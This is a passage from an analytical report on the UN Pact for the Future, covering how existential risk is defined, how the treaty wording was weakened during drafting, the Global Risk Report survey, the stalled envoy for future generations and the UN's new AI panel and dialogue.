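All the documented influence is therefore on reports by UN staff and agencies, who can consult whomever they like. Governments had to agree to the Pact, and the Simon Institute's paper was one of about 500 that the co-facilitators received. The only evidence that the institutes influenced the Pact's wording is resemblance and timing, which have other explanations. Sundaram and Mani themselves say that Covid-19 and the war between Russia and Ukraine drew attention to extreme risks in national and international forums.

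### Competing definitions

Neither the opening of the Pact nor its security chapter defines catastrophic or existential risk, and researchers don't agree on definitions either. Sundaram and Mani trace the term "existential risk" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 applied it to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Ord similarly defines it as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. The Future of Life Institute's definition covers events that could kill everyone, or so many people that the survivors could not rebuild today's standard of living. A permanent worldwide tyranny that killed no one could meet Ord's definition but not the institute's. In their review, Sundaram and Mani define existential risk more simply as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

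Most researchers treat existential risks as the extreme end of a wider class, global catastrophic risks, but they disagree about where that class begins:

- Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss.
- A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at 10% of the world's population, which today would be over 800 million people.
- Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25% in 2022, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply.
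- Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh avoided a number. They asked whether an event exceeds the resilience of the global human system.

The choice between a threshold of 10 million deaths and one of 10% of the world's population makes a big difference. The influenza pandemic of 1918 may have killed 100 million people, ten times the first threshold but only 5.4% of the population at the time. Sundaram and Mani give a lower count of 7 million deaths for Covid-19 and a higher one of perhaps 20 million, so by deaths alone it passes the first threshold only on the higher estimate. No event since the UN was founded has met the 10% threshold. The review counts the Black Death as a global catastrophe and puts its toll at over half the world's population, though historians usually give that share for Europe alone.

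Probability estimates also depend on definitions. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. His figure for volcanic eruptions is 1 in 10,000, while Michael Cassidy and Mani have argued that the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption is as high as 1 in 6. These two figures are not directly comparable, because Ord's is the chance that an eruption permanently destroys humanity's prospects, not just the chance that one occurs.

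Some researchers study how a disaster spreads rather than how many people it kills. Shahar Avin and colleagues ask which critical system fails, how the damage becomes global and why prevention fails. In their example, an asteroid hits because nobody can deflect it, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and harvests fail for lack of sunlight. This approach is more useful to a government because it shows where someone could intervene. It is also closer to the Pact's section on global shocks, which describes damage across many countries and sectors and sets no death threshold.

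### From the zero draft to the final text

The Pact is not a treaty, so its verbs have political but not legal force. They can commit states to do something, set an aim without promising a result, or merely acknowledge a situation.

Most of the Pact's actions begin with "We decide to", the strongest opening available, because the General Assembly uses "decide" for matters it is settling itself. But most of an action's meaning depends on the verb that follows. States that decide to "honour" an assurance take on a duty, while states that decide to "continue to assess" a risk promise only to go on studying it. Under one of the nuclear actions, they decide to "recognize" something. The zero draft usually used "commit", which is a promise about future conduct. It sounds weaker than "decide", but a commitment to a specific treaty is stronger than a decision to hold discussions.

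In the zero draft, states would have welcomed the recommendations in Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace*, a 2023 policy paper on security. In the final Pact, they "take note" of the paper. This wording is weaker than "welcome", and the General Assembly has formally treated it as neutral since 2001.

The table compares the zero draft of January 2024 with the text that states adopted in September, both published by the United Nations.

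| Subject | Zero draft | Final Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in general | Humanity faces "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" (acknowledgement) | States are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks" (acknowledgement) |
| Nuclear threat | Nuclear weapons "pose an existential threat" (acknowledgement) | Nuclear war "could pose an existential threat" (acknowledgement) |
| Nuclear policy | "Call upon" nuclear-weapon states to prevent use by mistake and plan further cuts (aim) | "Take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war" (duty, in general terms) |
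| Autonomous weapons | "Commit to concluding without delay a legally binding instrument" (duty) | "Advance with urgency discussions" (aim) |
| Military AI | "Commit to developing norms, rules and principles" (duty) | "Continue to assess" risks and opportunities (duty to study) |
| Biological risks | "Recognize" them and the need to prepare (acknowledgement) | "Address" them by "improving processes" (duty, no deadline) |
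| Military uses of biology | "Commit to exploring measures" on biotechnology and human enhancement (aim) | "Develop effective measures" against biological weapons (duty, no deadline) |
| Global shocks | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to set up an Emergency Platform (aim) | "Request" the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" (duty to consider) |
| Review of the Pact | By September 2026 (duty) | September 2028, by heads of state and government (duty) |

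States had never agreed to the zero draft, which the co-facilitators offered only as a "strong starting point", according to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future* (2024). A weaker clause in the final Pact may therefore show only that the co-facilitators had begun with ambitious language.

The Pact's general wording on danger became stronger during drafting. States removed "potentially", described the risks as "rising", and added that many of them result from "the choices we make". But they also cut "irreversibly" from the July draft's warning of "tipping irreversibly" into lasting crisis. In Sundaram and Mani's definition, irreversibility separates existential risks from other catastrophes, though the drafters may simply have been shortening the text.

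The nuclear passages moved in the opposite direction. Describing the weapons themselves as a threat to humanity's existence makes possessing them a problem, whereas describing only nuclear war that way lets a government keep its arsenal and argue that deterrence prevents war. The zero draft had also asked the nuclear-weapon states to reduce the role of these weapons in their security policies, but the final text no longer singles them out and places the duties on all states together. Those duties include honouring existing assurances against nuclear attack, such as those for nuclear-weapon-free zones. States also "recommit" to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, without setting a date.

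Between the zero draft and the final version, the Pact's language weakened most on AI. The zero draft would have committed states to a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In the final version, they agree to discuss an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it may not be a treaty. The Pact's digital annex, the Global Digital Compact, covers only the non-military domain. In it, states acknowledge "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" and a need for human oversight. The open letter's signatories had named AI as an existential risk, but states do not do so in that passage or in the security chapter.

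Biological risk is the exception, because here the final text goes further than the zero draft. The zero draft acknowledged biological risks and the need to prepare for them, whether a release was natural, accidental or deliberate. The final text adds prevention and says that states "decide" to act. States also undertake to develop measures against biological weapons, including "possible legally-binding measures". This commitment could matter a good deal, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system for checking compliance. The final text drops the clause on human enhancement for military purposes.

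### What became of the Emergency Platform

The zero draft would have had states encourage the Secretary-General to write protocols for an Emergency Platform and to convene it when a shock hit several regions of the world. Two of the three paragraphs on the platform contain reassurances that it would not be a standing body, would respect sovereignty, and would not affect the role of any existing intergovernmental body. The co-facilitators evidently expected states to worry that a Secretary-General could declare an emergency and then bypass them.

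The reassurances were not enough, and the final version of this section, Action 54, does not mention the platform. In it, states ask the Secretary-General to consider how to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. They define such a shock as an event that severely affects a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population and spreads across several sectors. An armed conflict does not qualify by itself. Covid-19 clearly meets this definition, though it falls far short of a global catastrophe under the 10% test.

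The Pact kept part of the platform proposal, with states promising to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening governments and coordinating the UN system during crises, which was the platform's main purpose. In the Global Risk Report, Guterres later promised to finalise "standard operating procedures" for such crises by December 2025, citing Action 54 as the basis. These procedures are close to the protocols in the zero draft, without the name that states had rejected. But Action 54 doesn't require the Secretary-General to publish anything or report back, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the result.

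### What the Global Risk Report measured

The United Nations based its first Global Risk Report on an online survey from February to May 2024. The report is dated 2024, but the UN released it in July 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*.

UN staff and researchers began with more than 100 risks from over 40 earlier reports and reduced them to 28. They defined a global risk as an event or condition that would do significant harm to "a large portion of humanity and the planet". This is a much lower threshold than the Global Challenges Foundation's 10%, even though the UN had consulted the foundation.

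Respondents rated each risk's likelihood by 2050 and its severity from 1 to 7, and the analysts combined the two ratings into an importance score. Each respondent also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify five randomly assigned risks, make them less likely and limit the damage.

The analysts kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because they were incomplete. Only 83 came from member states, each of which could count once. Risk experts and academics supplied 436, and civil society organisations supplied 387. The survey defined civil society organisations as NGOs with consultative status, so the NGO Committee's admission decisions also affected who could answer in that group. Europe and North America accounted for 46% of all responses.

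Inaction on climate change ranked first for importance, followed by large-scale pollution, then misinformation and disinformation. Large-scale war ranked tenth, biological risks eleventh, a new pandemic twelfth, weapons of mass destruction sixteenth, and AI with other frontier technologies seventeenth. Forty-two percent of respondents expected AI and frontier technologies to do serious harm in the next one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk.

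The average preparedness score was 4.3 out of 7. Events in space, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts, scored lowest at 3.6, and inaction on climate change scored highest at 4.8. The range is narrow, so the ranking depends on small differences.

The report singles out 11 risks as "Global Vulnerabilities" because respondents considered them important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for them. These risks include AI, pandemics, biological risks, cyber security and disinformation. The list does not include large-scale war or weapons of mass destruction, though nuclear war is the only danger that states call a possible existential threat in the Pact's security chapter.

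The survey's method explains some of this mismatch. The severity scale stops at "extremely severe", so a respondent could give the same score of 7 to widespread pollution and to a war that ended civilisation. Respondents did not have to say whether humanity could recover. The description of AI risk mentioned inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation but not a loss of human control. The survey is a reasonable guide to what informed people worry about, as the UN intended, but it provides little information about the extreme cases studied by institutes such as the Cambridge centre.

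Respondents saw joint action by several governments as the most effective response overall. They named weak governance or coordination as the main obstacle, followed by a lack of political consensus.

### Superficial commitments or a floor

*With climate change now at our doors* (2024), a Club of Rome opinion article that appeared ten days after the summit, welcomed the Pact's sentence on catastrophic and existential risks but called the commitments "superficial". It argued that states had made incremental changes, relied on existing frameworks and set no concrete targets, and that the finance was inadequate. The article blamed governments rather than the UN, and called for states to declare a planetary emergency, reform the Security Council's veto and form a coalition of the most ambitious countries, with citizens' assemblies to hold leaders to account. The Club, a network concerned with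 the planet's limits, notes that the article gives only its authors' views.

The complaint about targets goes too far. In the Pact, states repeat the 1.5°C temperature goal and call for tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030. But these targets come from earlier climate agreements, which supports the paper's point about existing frameworks. The drafting history also supports the paper. In the January draft, states would set a deadline for ending fossil fuel subsidies. By September, they would phase out "inefficient" ones "as soon as possible".

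A defender of the Pact could reply that a text adopted by consensus gives later negotiations a starting point. Diplomats reuse language that every state has accepted, so a government that wants to go further doesn't have to argue again about whether the danger exists. Guterres's use of Action 54 is a small example, since even a request to "consider approaches" gave UN staff a reason to write emergency procedures.

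This defence works better for the biological clauses than for those on military AI. The biological clauses give negotiators something to build on, because all states have now accepted that legally binding measures are possible. The promise to continue assessing the risks of military AI adds very little to existing commitments. Agreed wording can also hold back later work. For example, a state that opposes an Emergency Platform can now cite the words "within existing authorities".

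### Delivery by the end of 2026

Assessments in the first year after the summit were bleak. In May 2025, Sundaram and Mani described the governance of global catastrophic risks as fragmented and, in many cases, insufficient. Institutions mostly deal with one hazard at a time, and few address the weaknesses that let one disaster trigger another. Even for biological and nuclear risks, where governance is more advanced, they were unsure that anyone plans for the most extreme cases. Guterres wrote in the preface to the Global Risk Report that the world remained "dangerously unprepared" for the risks that matter most. These were assessments of the state of the world more than of the Pact, which was less than a year old.

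In the Pact, states recognised the need for "deep, rapid and sustained reductions" in greenhouse gas emissions. Global emissions were still growing in 2025, by 380 million tonnes according to a Club of Rome notice of September 2026. One year doesn't settle whether states will meet the goals set for 2030 or 2050.

The Pact has no independent monitor. States are to carry it out through intergovernmental processes "where they exist", and heads of state and government will review it in September 2028. The zero draft called for them to finish a first review by September 2026. It also encouraged stakeholders to help carry out the Pact, but the adopted Pact's paragraph on follow-up does not mention them.

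Until that review, the main test is the one Guterres set, a second Global Risk Report. The UN has promised it by the end of December 2026, with new survey results and an account of progress in reducing global risks. A repeat survey could show whether people think institutions are better prepared than in 2024, but opinions alone cannot show whether a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has become less likely.

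## The Declaration on Future Generations and its missing envoy

The Pact's second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, deals most directly with people who are not yet born. In it, states define future generations as all generations that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, which excludes today's children. The Declaration is five or six pages long and has a preamble, ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. The ambassadors of Jamaica and the Netherlands co-facilitated the talks.

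Many campaigners wanted the UN to appoint an envoy for future generations. In the Declaration, states only "take note" of the idea. Two weeks after the summit, a senior UN official promised an appointment, but as of early December 2026 nobody holds the post.

### What campaigners asked for

United Nations University, the UN's research arm, traces ideas similar to the envoy back to the Brundtland Commission, whose 1987 report made "sustainable development" a common term. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed both an envoy and a declaration in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021. The idea of an envoy did not originate with NGOs, and when the co-facilitators collected written input for their first draft, in the winter of 2023–24, outside groups were mostly arguing for stronger versions of Guterres's proposals.

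More than 70 civil society organisations appear in the United Nations' *Compilation of Stakeholders’ written inputs for the Declaration on Future Generations*, along with youth groups, universities, companies and a dozen UN bodies. The contributors range from Save the Children and the International Chamber of Commerce to an observatory that builds radio telescopes. One wanted states to protect young people who take part in demonstrations, and another asked for respect for the "rights and interests" of future generations, including an entitlement to a clean environment, natural resources, peace and cultural heritage.

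Specialists in the field made fewer proposals. The Blavatnik School of Government (2024), at the University of Oxford, proposed an envoy and a UN forum that would work together to help countries put the Declaration into practice and learn from one another. Other groups wanted governments to assess how new policies would affect future generations before adopting them.

The most ambitious demand was for future generations to have rights. A group of legal and human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations in February 2023, after six years of research and consultation with civil society groups and scholars. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* explains that the Principles recognise future generations as holders of human rights under existing international law. Supporters point out that human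 rights treaties contain no clause limiting these rights to people alive today. The Principles are an expert interpretation of the law, not a treaty, and no government has adopted them.

If future people have rights, today's governments have duties to them that someone could ask a court to enforce, whereas if they have only interests, a government can consider those interests and still decide that something else matters more. A sceptic might object that people who don't exist yet cannot hold rights, and that today's policies partly determine who will be born, so it is hard to say whose right a government has violated. The usual reply is that some people will almost certainly exist in the future and will need clean water whoever they are.

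### A traffic-light rating of the zero draft

The co-facilitators released the zero draft on 26 March 2024. The School of International Futures' *Achieving high ambition commitments to Future Generations* graded it within weeks. The school (SOIF) is a non-profit that promotes foresight, the structured study of possible futures. It worked on the paper with the Future of Climate Cooperation, an Oxford research project.

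The rating was part of a lobbying campaign. States had until 19 April to comment on the draft, so the two organisations attached a letter that supporters could send to their foreign ministries, preferably by 17 April. They had circulated proposed wording to ministries in the same way in February.

The raters used five colours to rate the text against nine criteria, which a network of campaigners had agreed the year before. Green meant satisfactory ambition and clear language, amber/green that the wording could be clearer or stronger, and amber that important wording was unclear or missing. Amber/red meant a risk that the work would split into compartments, or that states would settle for the least they could all accept. Red meant that the item was absent. The table gives eight of the criteria.

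| What the raters looked for | Rating | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic optimism that drives reform | Amber/green | The tone did not match the scale of change needed |
| Links between different reforms | Amber/red | Officials might run each reform as a separate technical project |
| An envoy with proper resources, appointed before the summit | Amber/green | No sign of funding |
| Support for innovative practices around the world | Amber/red | Diplomats in New York knew little about work in their own countries |
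| Young leaders' views and foresight in all the summit's themes | Amber | Talks on most other chapters of the Pact ran separately |
| A declaration of future generations' rights that drives national reform | Amber | Not practical enough to change laws and institutions |
| A connected view of the world that looks beyond 2030 | Amber/red | Little structured work on long-term scenarios |
| Fairness between generations, with assessments of policy | Amber/green | Unclear how the assessments would change decisions |

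The ninth criterion was a programme to train governments and UN staff in foresight. The raters saw growing interest among states but no coordinated UN programme.

The raters scored the proposal for an envoy amber/green, one of the three best scores they gave. The zero draft would have had states "encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one. The raters liked this verb because choosing envoys is the Secretary-General's prerogative, and they did not want states to start deciding such appointments. But they found no sign that anyone would pay for the post, and they wanted the envoy to publish reports and review each country's progress.

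That score looks generous in hindsight, because money turned out to be the main obstacle. The colour scale mostly measures wording, so a well-worded clause without a budget could score well. The raters were also judging how far states had accepted proposals from the raters' own network, not whether the text would help future people. Their criterion on rights was that the declaration should enshrine them, but they commented on its practicality and did not say whether the draft recognised any rights.

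### From rights to "needs and interests"

By the second revision, the United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the standard phrase was "needs and interests", and the draft contained one explicit right of future generations, to the highest attainable standard of health. Under the third revision, the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), states would protect "the right" to health in order to promote well-being for present and future generations, without attributing that right to future generations. This small change in wording removed the last passage that fitted the Maastricht Principles.

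The other demands shrank between the same two drafts.

| Demand | Rev. 2 | Rev. 3 |
|---|---|---|
| An envoy | "Request" the Secretary-General to appoint one | "Take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint one |
| A forum | A review meeting every five years, a regular item on the General Assembly's agenda, or both | One review meeting, in the Assembly's 83rd session |
| Progress reports | Periodic | One, for the review meeting |
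| Impact assessments | Promote them while "transforming" accounting systems | Promote them while "strengthening" those systems |
| Rights | A right of future generations to health | No right specifically for future generations |

States weakened the text less than the table suggests. In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators had put "and/or" in brackets between the envoy, the meetings and the reports, so states could already choose among them. States kept a weak version of several items, but "take note" commits nobody to anything, and they agreed to a single meeting rather than a forum.

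The drafts do not show who asked for the softer wording. *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, by WFM Canada, which campaigns for stronger world institutions, blames governments that do not want strong oversight of their policies. This is plausible, since an envoy who reviewed national progress, as SOIF had proposed, could have embarrassed them.

The Declaration says little about extreme risks. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in Rev. 3, although both appear in the Pact. States would invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges", reduce the risks of new technologies and seek a world without nuclear weapons. Most of the commitments concern present-day policy, such as education, health, migration, gender equality and poverty. In *Broken Silence*, a commentary on Rev. 3, Surasky objects that these promises are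 so general that it is hard to see what they offer future generations in particular. States had also already promised most of this elsewhere, although a peaceful and well-educated world would still be a good inheritance.

### The broken silence of August 2024

On 13 August the co-facilitators placed Rev. 3 under a silence procedure. Three days later they told states that several delegations had broken the silence. Surasky lists the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and some members of the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries. (The same commentary wrongly names the United Kingdom as co-facilitator instead of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, so its list of objectors deserves some caution.)

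The objections covered 21 of the 43 paragraphs and the sentence introducing the guiding principles. They included 11 of the 13 commitments. Surasky goes through the disputed paragraphs one by one, and the main arguments were familiar from other UN talks:

- **Human rights.** States disagreed about the right to development, women's leadership and Indigenous peoples' part in decisions. The promise of universal health coverage raised concerns about intellectual property in medicines.
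- **Climate.** Developing countries wanted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which expects more from richer states.
- **The colonial past.** One paragraph promised to remedy "past tragedies", which bears on claims for reparations. Another dealt with returning cultural property.
- **Security.** Rev. 3 had a new commitment to seek a world without nuclear weapons.
- **Society.** The role of families, migration and the phrase "feminization of poverty" all drew objections.

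Some states even objected to the paragraph reaffirming the UN Charter and their existing obligations under international law. The definition of future generations and the envoy drew no such objections. Once the text used the verb "take note", opponents of an envoy had little reason to break silence over it.

The dispute also left outside experts with little to contribute. Experts in impact assessment have no special authority on the return of museum objects or the meaning of "family". NGOs could watch these talks, unlike those on the Pact itself, but by August states had moved on to arguing about subjects on which they had held fixed positions for decades.

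The co-facilitators consulted the objectors and sent a revised text to the president of the General Assembly on 9 September. Surasky's *Declaration on Future Generations* describes the changes to six of the disputed paragraphs. The wording on nuclear weapons changed from "seeking a safer world" without them to "steadfastly advancing our efforts" towards that goal. States would now improve the "availability and flexibility" of legal migration routes instead of expanding them. Indigenous peoples gained a stated right to take part in decisions, but only in matters affecting their rights.

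The other 15 disputed paragraphs stayed as they were. In their letter, the co-facilitators reported that one unnamed delegation still had concerns about the paragraphs on families and nuclear weapons, and another about those on past tragedies and migration. So most objectors had either accepted the August wording or stopped contesting it. Surasky thought consensus was distant and expected states to postpone the hardest issues and adopt a weak text. States adopted the Declaration 13 days later.

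*One Year in Practice* (Arakkal, West and colleagues, 2025), SOIF's update to its handbook on carrying out the Declaration, calls the Declaration the only part of the Pact that states adopted by consensus. This is misleading, because the Assembly adopted the Pact and both annexes together in a single resolution.

NGOs reacted warmly to the Declaration. Cecilia Schirmeister, who represents the Baha'i International Community at the UN, called it "a tremendous victory" in CIVICUS's *Civil society will help bring the UN Declaration on Future Generations*. Schirmeister acknowledged that negotiators had narrowed some aspirations, and compared the result to the early human rights texts, which also began as words on paper.

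### Was it the first agreement of its kind?

In the Declaration, states enshrined the goal of safeguarding future generations in international agreements "for the first time", according to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page on the UN's website that tracks progress. Daniella Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, makes a similar claim in a review for Stakeholder Forum, a sustainable development NGO (Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*).

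The claim is wrong as it stands. In the 1992 UN climate convention, a binding treaty, states agreed that they should protect the climate "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". The preamble of Rev. 3 itself recalls a pledge to future generations in the 1992 Rio Declaration.

An even closer precedent is the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 1997. Its first article makes present generations responsible for fully safeguarding the "needs and interests" of present and future generations, the phrase central to the 2024 declaration. The 1997 declaration also retreated from rights, as the 2024 one later did. Experts who met under UNESCO's auspices in 1994 had drafted a declaration on the human rights of future generations,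 but governments later chose to speak of responsibilities.

The UN could defend a narrower claim, that the 2024 text is the first declaration devoted to future generations that world leaders have adopted in the General Assembly. Every UN member has a seat there, whereas the United States was not a member of UNESCO in 1997. The declaration also sets a date for a review and covers all areas of policy, unlike the climate convention, which covers one subject. Arakkal and colleagues are more careful than the UN, and describe new momentum for an old principle.

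### An appointment "in the coming weeks"

On 7 October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury. Many people who followed the subject had assumed the idea had been dropped, including, as United Nations University admitted, its own staff. By 5 November the Stimson Center, an American think tank, was already discussing who should get the job in *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024).

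WFM-IGP, an international federalist organisation, and its partners wrote to the Pact's co-facilitators, approached sympathetic governments and held public events. WFM-IGP credited this lobbying with building support for the envoy proposal and ensuring that the Declaration mentioned it. The lobbying may well have helped keep the proposal in the text, but states still weakened the wording, and Guterres had his own reasons to pursue an idea he had put forward in 2021.

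Guterres could choose an envoy, but a permanent office needed either a budget from member states or donations. Just before the summit, UN staff had told states that carrying out one paragraph of the Declaration would cost money. A budget committee's report, the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), put the first funding request at $8.474 million for 2025. About $5.2 million was for the Pact and $3.3 million for the Global Digital Compact, which left nothing for the Declaration. Guterres did not appoint an envoy in the weeks that Ryder had spoken of.

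In the foreword to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), dated 28 May, Guterres proposed regular funding for the envoy's office within a total of $3.7 billion. The timing was bad because members had owed the UN $760 million at the end of 2024, the organisation was restricting its spending to avoid running out of cash, and Guterres had launched UN80, a cost-cutting and reform programme, in March.

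In June the member states' budgetary committee rejected the post, Adam Day reports in United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. Neither Day nor Tilbury says which states opposed it. In September Guterres's revised budget cut the proposed number of UN posts from 13,809 to 11,594, and by October the budget proposal no longer included the envoy. The General Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote on 30 December, IISD reports.

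Lack of money is a good explanation, but probably not a complete one. The Global Digital Compact belongs to the same resolution, and Guterres based a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on one of its paragraphs. The May budget had extra money for that office in the same year that states refused the envoy. The comparison is imperfect because the digital office took over the staff and work of an existing technology envoy. But states had agreed to a mandate for the digital office, whereas they had only noted the proposal for a future generations envoy.

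Day argued that states should reverse the decision. Day said an envoy could give UN80 a purpose beyond savings, help states judge which of the UN's tasks matter most in the long run, and speak up for small countries and young people. Day conceded that an envoy could not make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget. A delegate looking for savings could also fairly object that a new senior official would add costs.

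On the Declaration's first anniversary, the School of International Futures' open letter *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* called for an envoy to be appointed before the end of 2025, with support from philanthropic donors to address the objection about cost. Its first signatories included the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales and the chair of a caucus on the future in Kenya's Senate. They asked supporters to send copies to their countries' missions in New York.

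According to the letter, the envoy's terms of reference include supporting states in applying the Declaration, connecting it with other UN negotiations, and promoting it within the UN system. In 2024 SOIF had wanted the envoy to have the power to review national progress, but none of these tasks provides it, so even a funded envoy could advise and advocate but not hold governments to account.

### A completed milestone and an empty post

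The UN's tracking page for paragraph 32(a), the clause on the envoy, marks its only milestone as "Completed". But the same page states that the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of UN reform and the organisation's finances.

Both statements are accurate, because the milestone required only that terms of reference and budget proposals be "ready for consideration when relevant" by 31 July 2025, not that an envoy be appointed. UN staff wrote the documents, so they met the milestone, although by then the budgetary committee had already refused the money.

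Staff could hardly have missed this milestone. In paragraph 32(a), states merely take note of a proposal, which they did when they adopted the Declaration. UN officials had to invent a further step to track, and they chose one within their own control. The lead entity for the paragraph is the Secretary-General's executive office, which was also responsible for the proposal. The page discloses the hold, but anyone who measures progress on the Declaration by counting completed milestones would count this one as a success. A milestone such as "envoy in office" would have avoided this.

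According to the page, the next step is up to member states, "including in the context of the UN80 initiative". A working group led by Jamaica and New Zealand has since reported on how states create and review the UN's tasks, and the Assembly adopted a resolution on 31 March 2026. Tilbury found that this had not unblocked the appointment. Guterres has announced no envoy since and leaves office on 31 December 2026, so the decision will almost certainly fall to the next Secretary-General.

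### Carrying on without an envoy

Other parts of the Declaration need less money. In one, states want the UN system to develop a more "future-oriented" culture. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31*, another tracking page, lists the milestone as a network of focal points (staff in each UN body responsible for the subject), with guidance for their work. The deadline was 30 June 2026, and the UN planned a first meeting for the first quarter of that year. Tilbury, writing after the deadline, still called the network "incoming", which suggests it was late.

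Jamaica and the Netherlands also convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, an informal coalition of states that promotes the Declaration. In 2025, they and Kenya co-hosted a series of discussions with SOIF on subjects such as debt, the African Union's long-term plans and UN80. SOIF, which had lobbied foreign ministries from outside in 2024, was now running meetings with three of the governments concerned, and this gave it closer access than any accreditation rule would have.

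SOIF's evidence on results is mixed. Arakkal and colleagues found that awareness of the Declaration was low in many parts of national governments, and that work on it lacked money at every level. They consulted 32 experts from SOIF's own network, who were more likely than most to notice progress. Their examples of good practice include Norway, where an assembly of 56 citizens met between January and May 2025 and made 19 recommendations on how the country should use its wealth. But seven Norwegian civil society organisations started the assembly, and the account doesn't show that they did so because of the Declaration. Some other examples predate the Declaration, such as the provisions on fairness between generations in Kenya's 2010 constitution.

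On 4 March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. Under the strategy, the Commission will use foresight and impact assessments in its policymaking and develop an index of inequality between generations. A named commissioner is responsible, and a progress report is due in early 2028. Tilbury contrasts the strategy with the stalled envoy, but the Commission has its own staff and budget and did not need 193 governments to agree.

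States took stock of the whole Pact at an informal UN meeting on 14 July 2026. According to IISD, some described how they had used the Declaration at home and in the UN80 talks. Amina Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general, said that UN teams were helping governments with foresight and checking whether national laws protect future generations. The UN transcript shows that no one mentioned the envoy in the opening speeches. Civil society representatives had met Mohammed and the Assembly's president separately that morning, and a United Nations University director passed on their views to the states.

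Under paragraph 32 of the Declaration, the General Assembly will hold a high-level meeting on future generations during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General will write a report for it. States also plan to review the Pact at the start of that session. The meeting on future generations is supposed to be "inclusive", but that term doesn't specify whether NGOs will be able to speak or see drafts.

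States have no duty to submit national reports to the review, although SOIF asked for this in 2024. The review will therefore depend largely on the Secretary-General's report. If UN staff base that report on the existing milestones, they could record paragraph 32(a) as completed. NGOs can publish their own assessments, as SOIF did with its traffic-light ratings, but they have no formal role in checking whether governments have kept their promises.

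## The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel

The Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex, has led to more than the Declaration on Future Generations has. In it, states decided to create a scientific panel on artificial intelligence and a regular meeting on how to govern it, and both had started by July 2026. NGOs, companies and universities could register for the meeting, submit papers and co-chair some of the discussions, which gave them far more access than they had to the talks on the Pact. But governments did not negotiate or decide anything there.

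### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

In 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. The following year they recommended both the dialogue and the panel in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), the experts had found that international cooperation on AI left out the countries of the Global South and that AI was developing faster than any existing institution could manage. States took up the proposal in the Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future, but left the rules of both bodies for later talks.

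Those talks ran in New York from January to August 2025, with Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the 24 June revision limited the draft to non-military AI, barred UN employees from the panel and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. It also called for new co-facilitators to prepare a separate resolution on AI governance before states review the Compact in 2027.

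The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), dropped the planned resolution. Instead, the co-chairs of the second annual meeting will hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". This is much vaguer, since a common understanding could be a detailed text or a list of headings. The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

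| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, for three years | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Who chooses them | The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints | No rule |
| Work | Assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Up to two days of discussion a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
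| Result | An annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs | A summary by two co-chairs, whom the Assembly's president appoints |
| What non-state participants may do | Apply for a seat, or advise informally if the Panel consults them | Join the plenary and thematic discussions, and contribute views |

Resolution 79/325 helped NGOs because it gave states no procedure for objecting to organisations that wanted to attend the Dialogue. The Summit of the Future had a list of names that states could object to, and a single state can keep an organisation out of the UN's cyber security talks by objecting. The resolution left admission to the Dialogue to the UN staff who organised it.

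### Getting into the Dialogue

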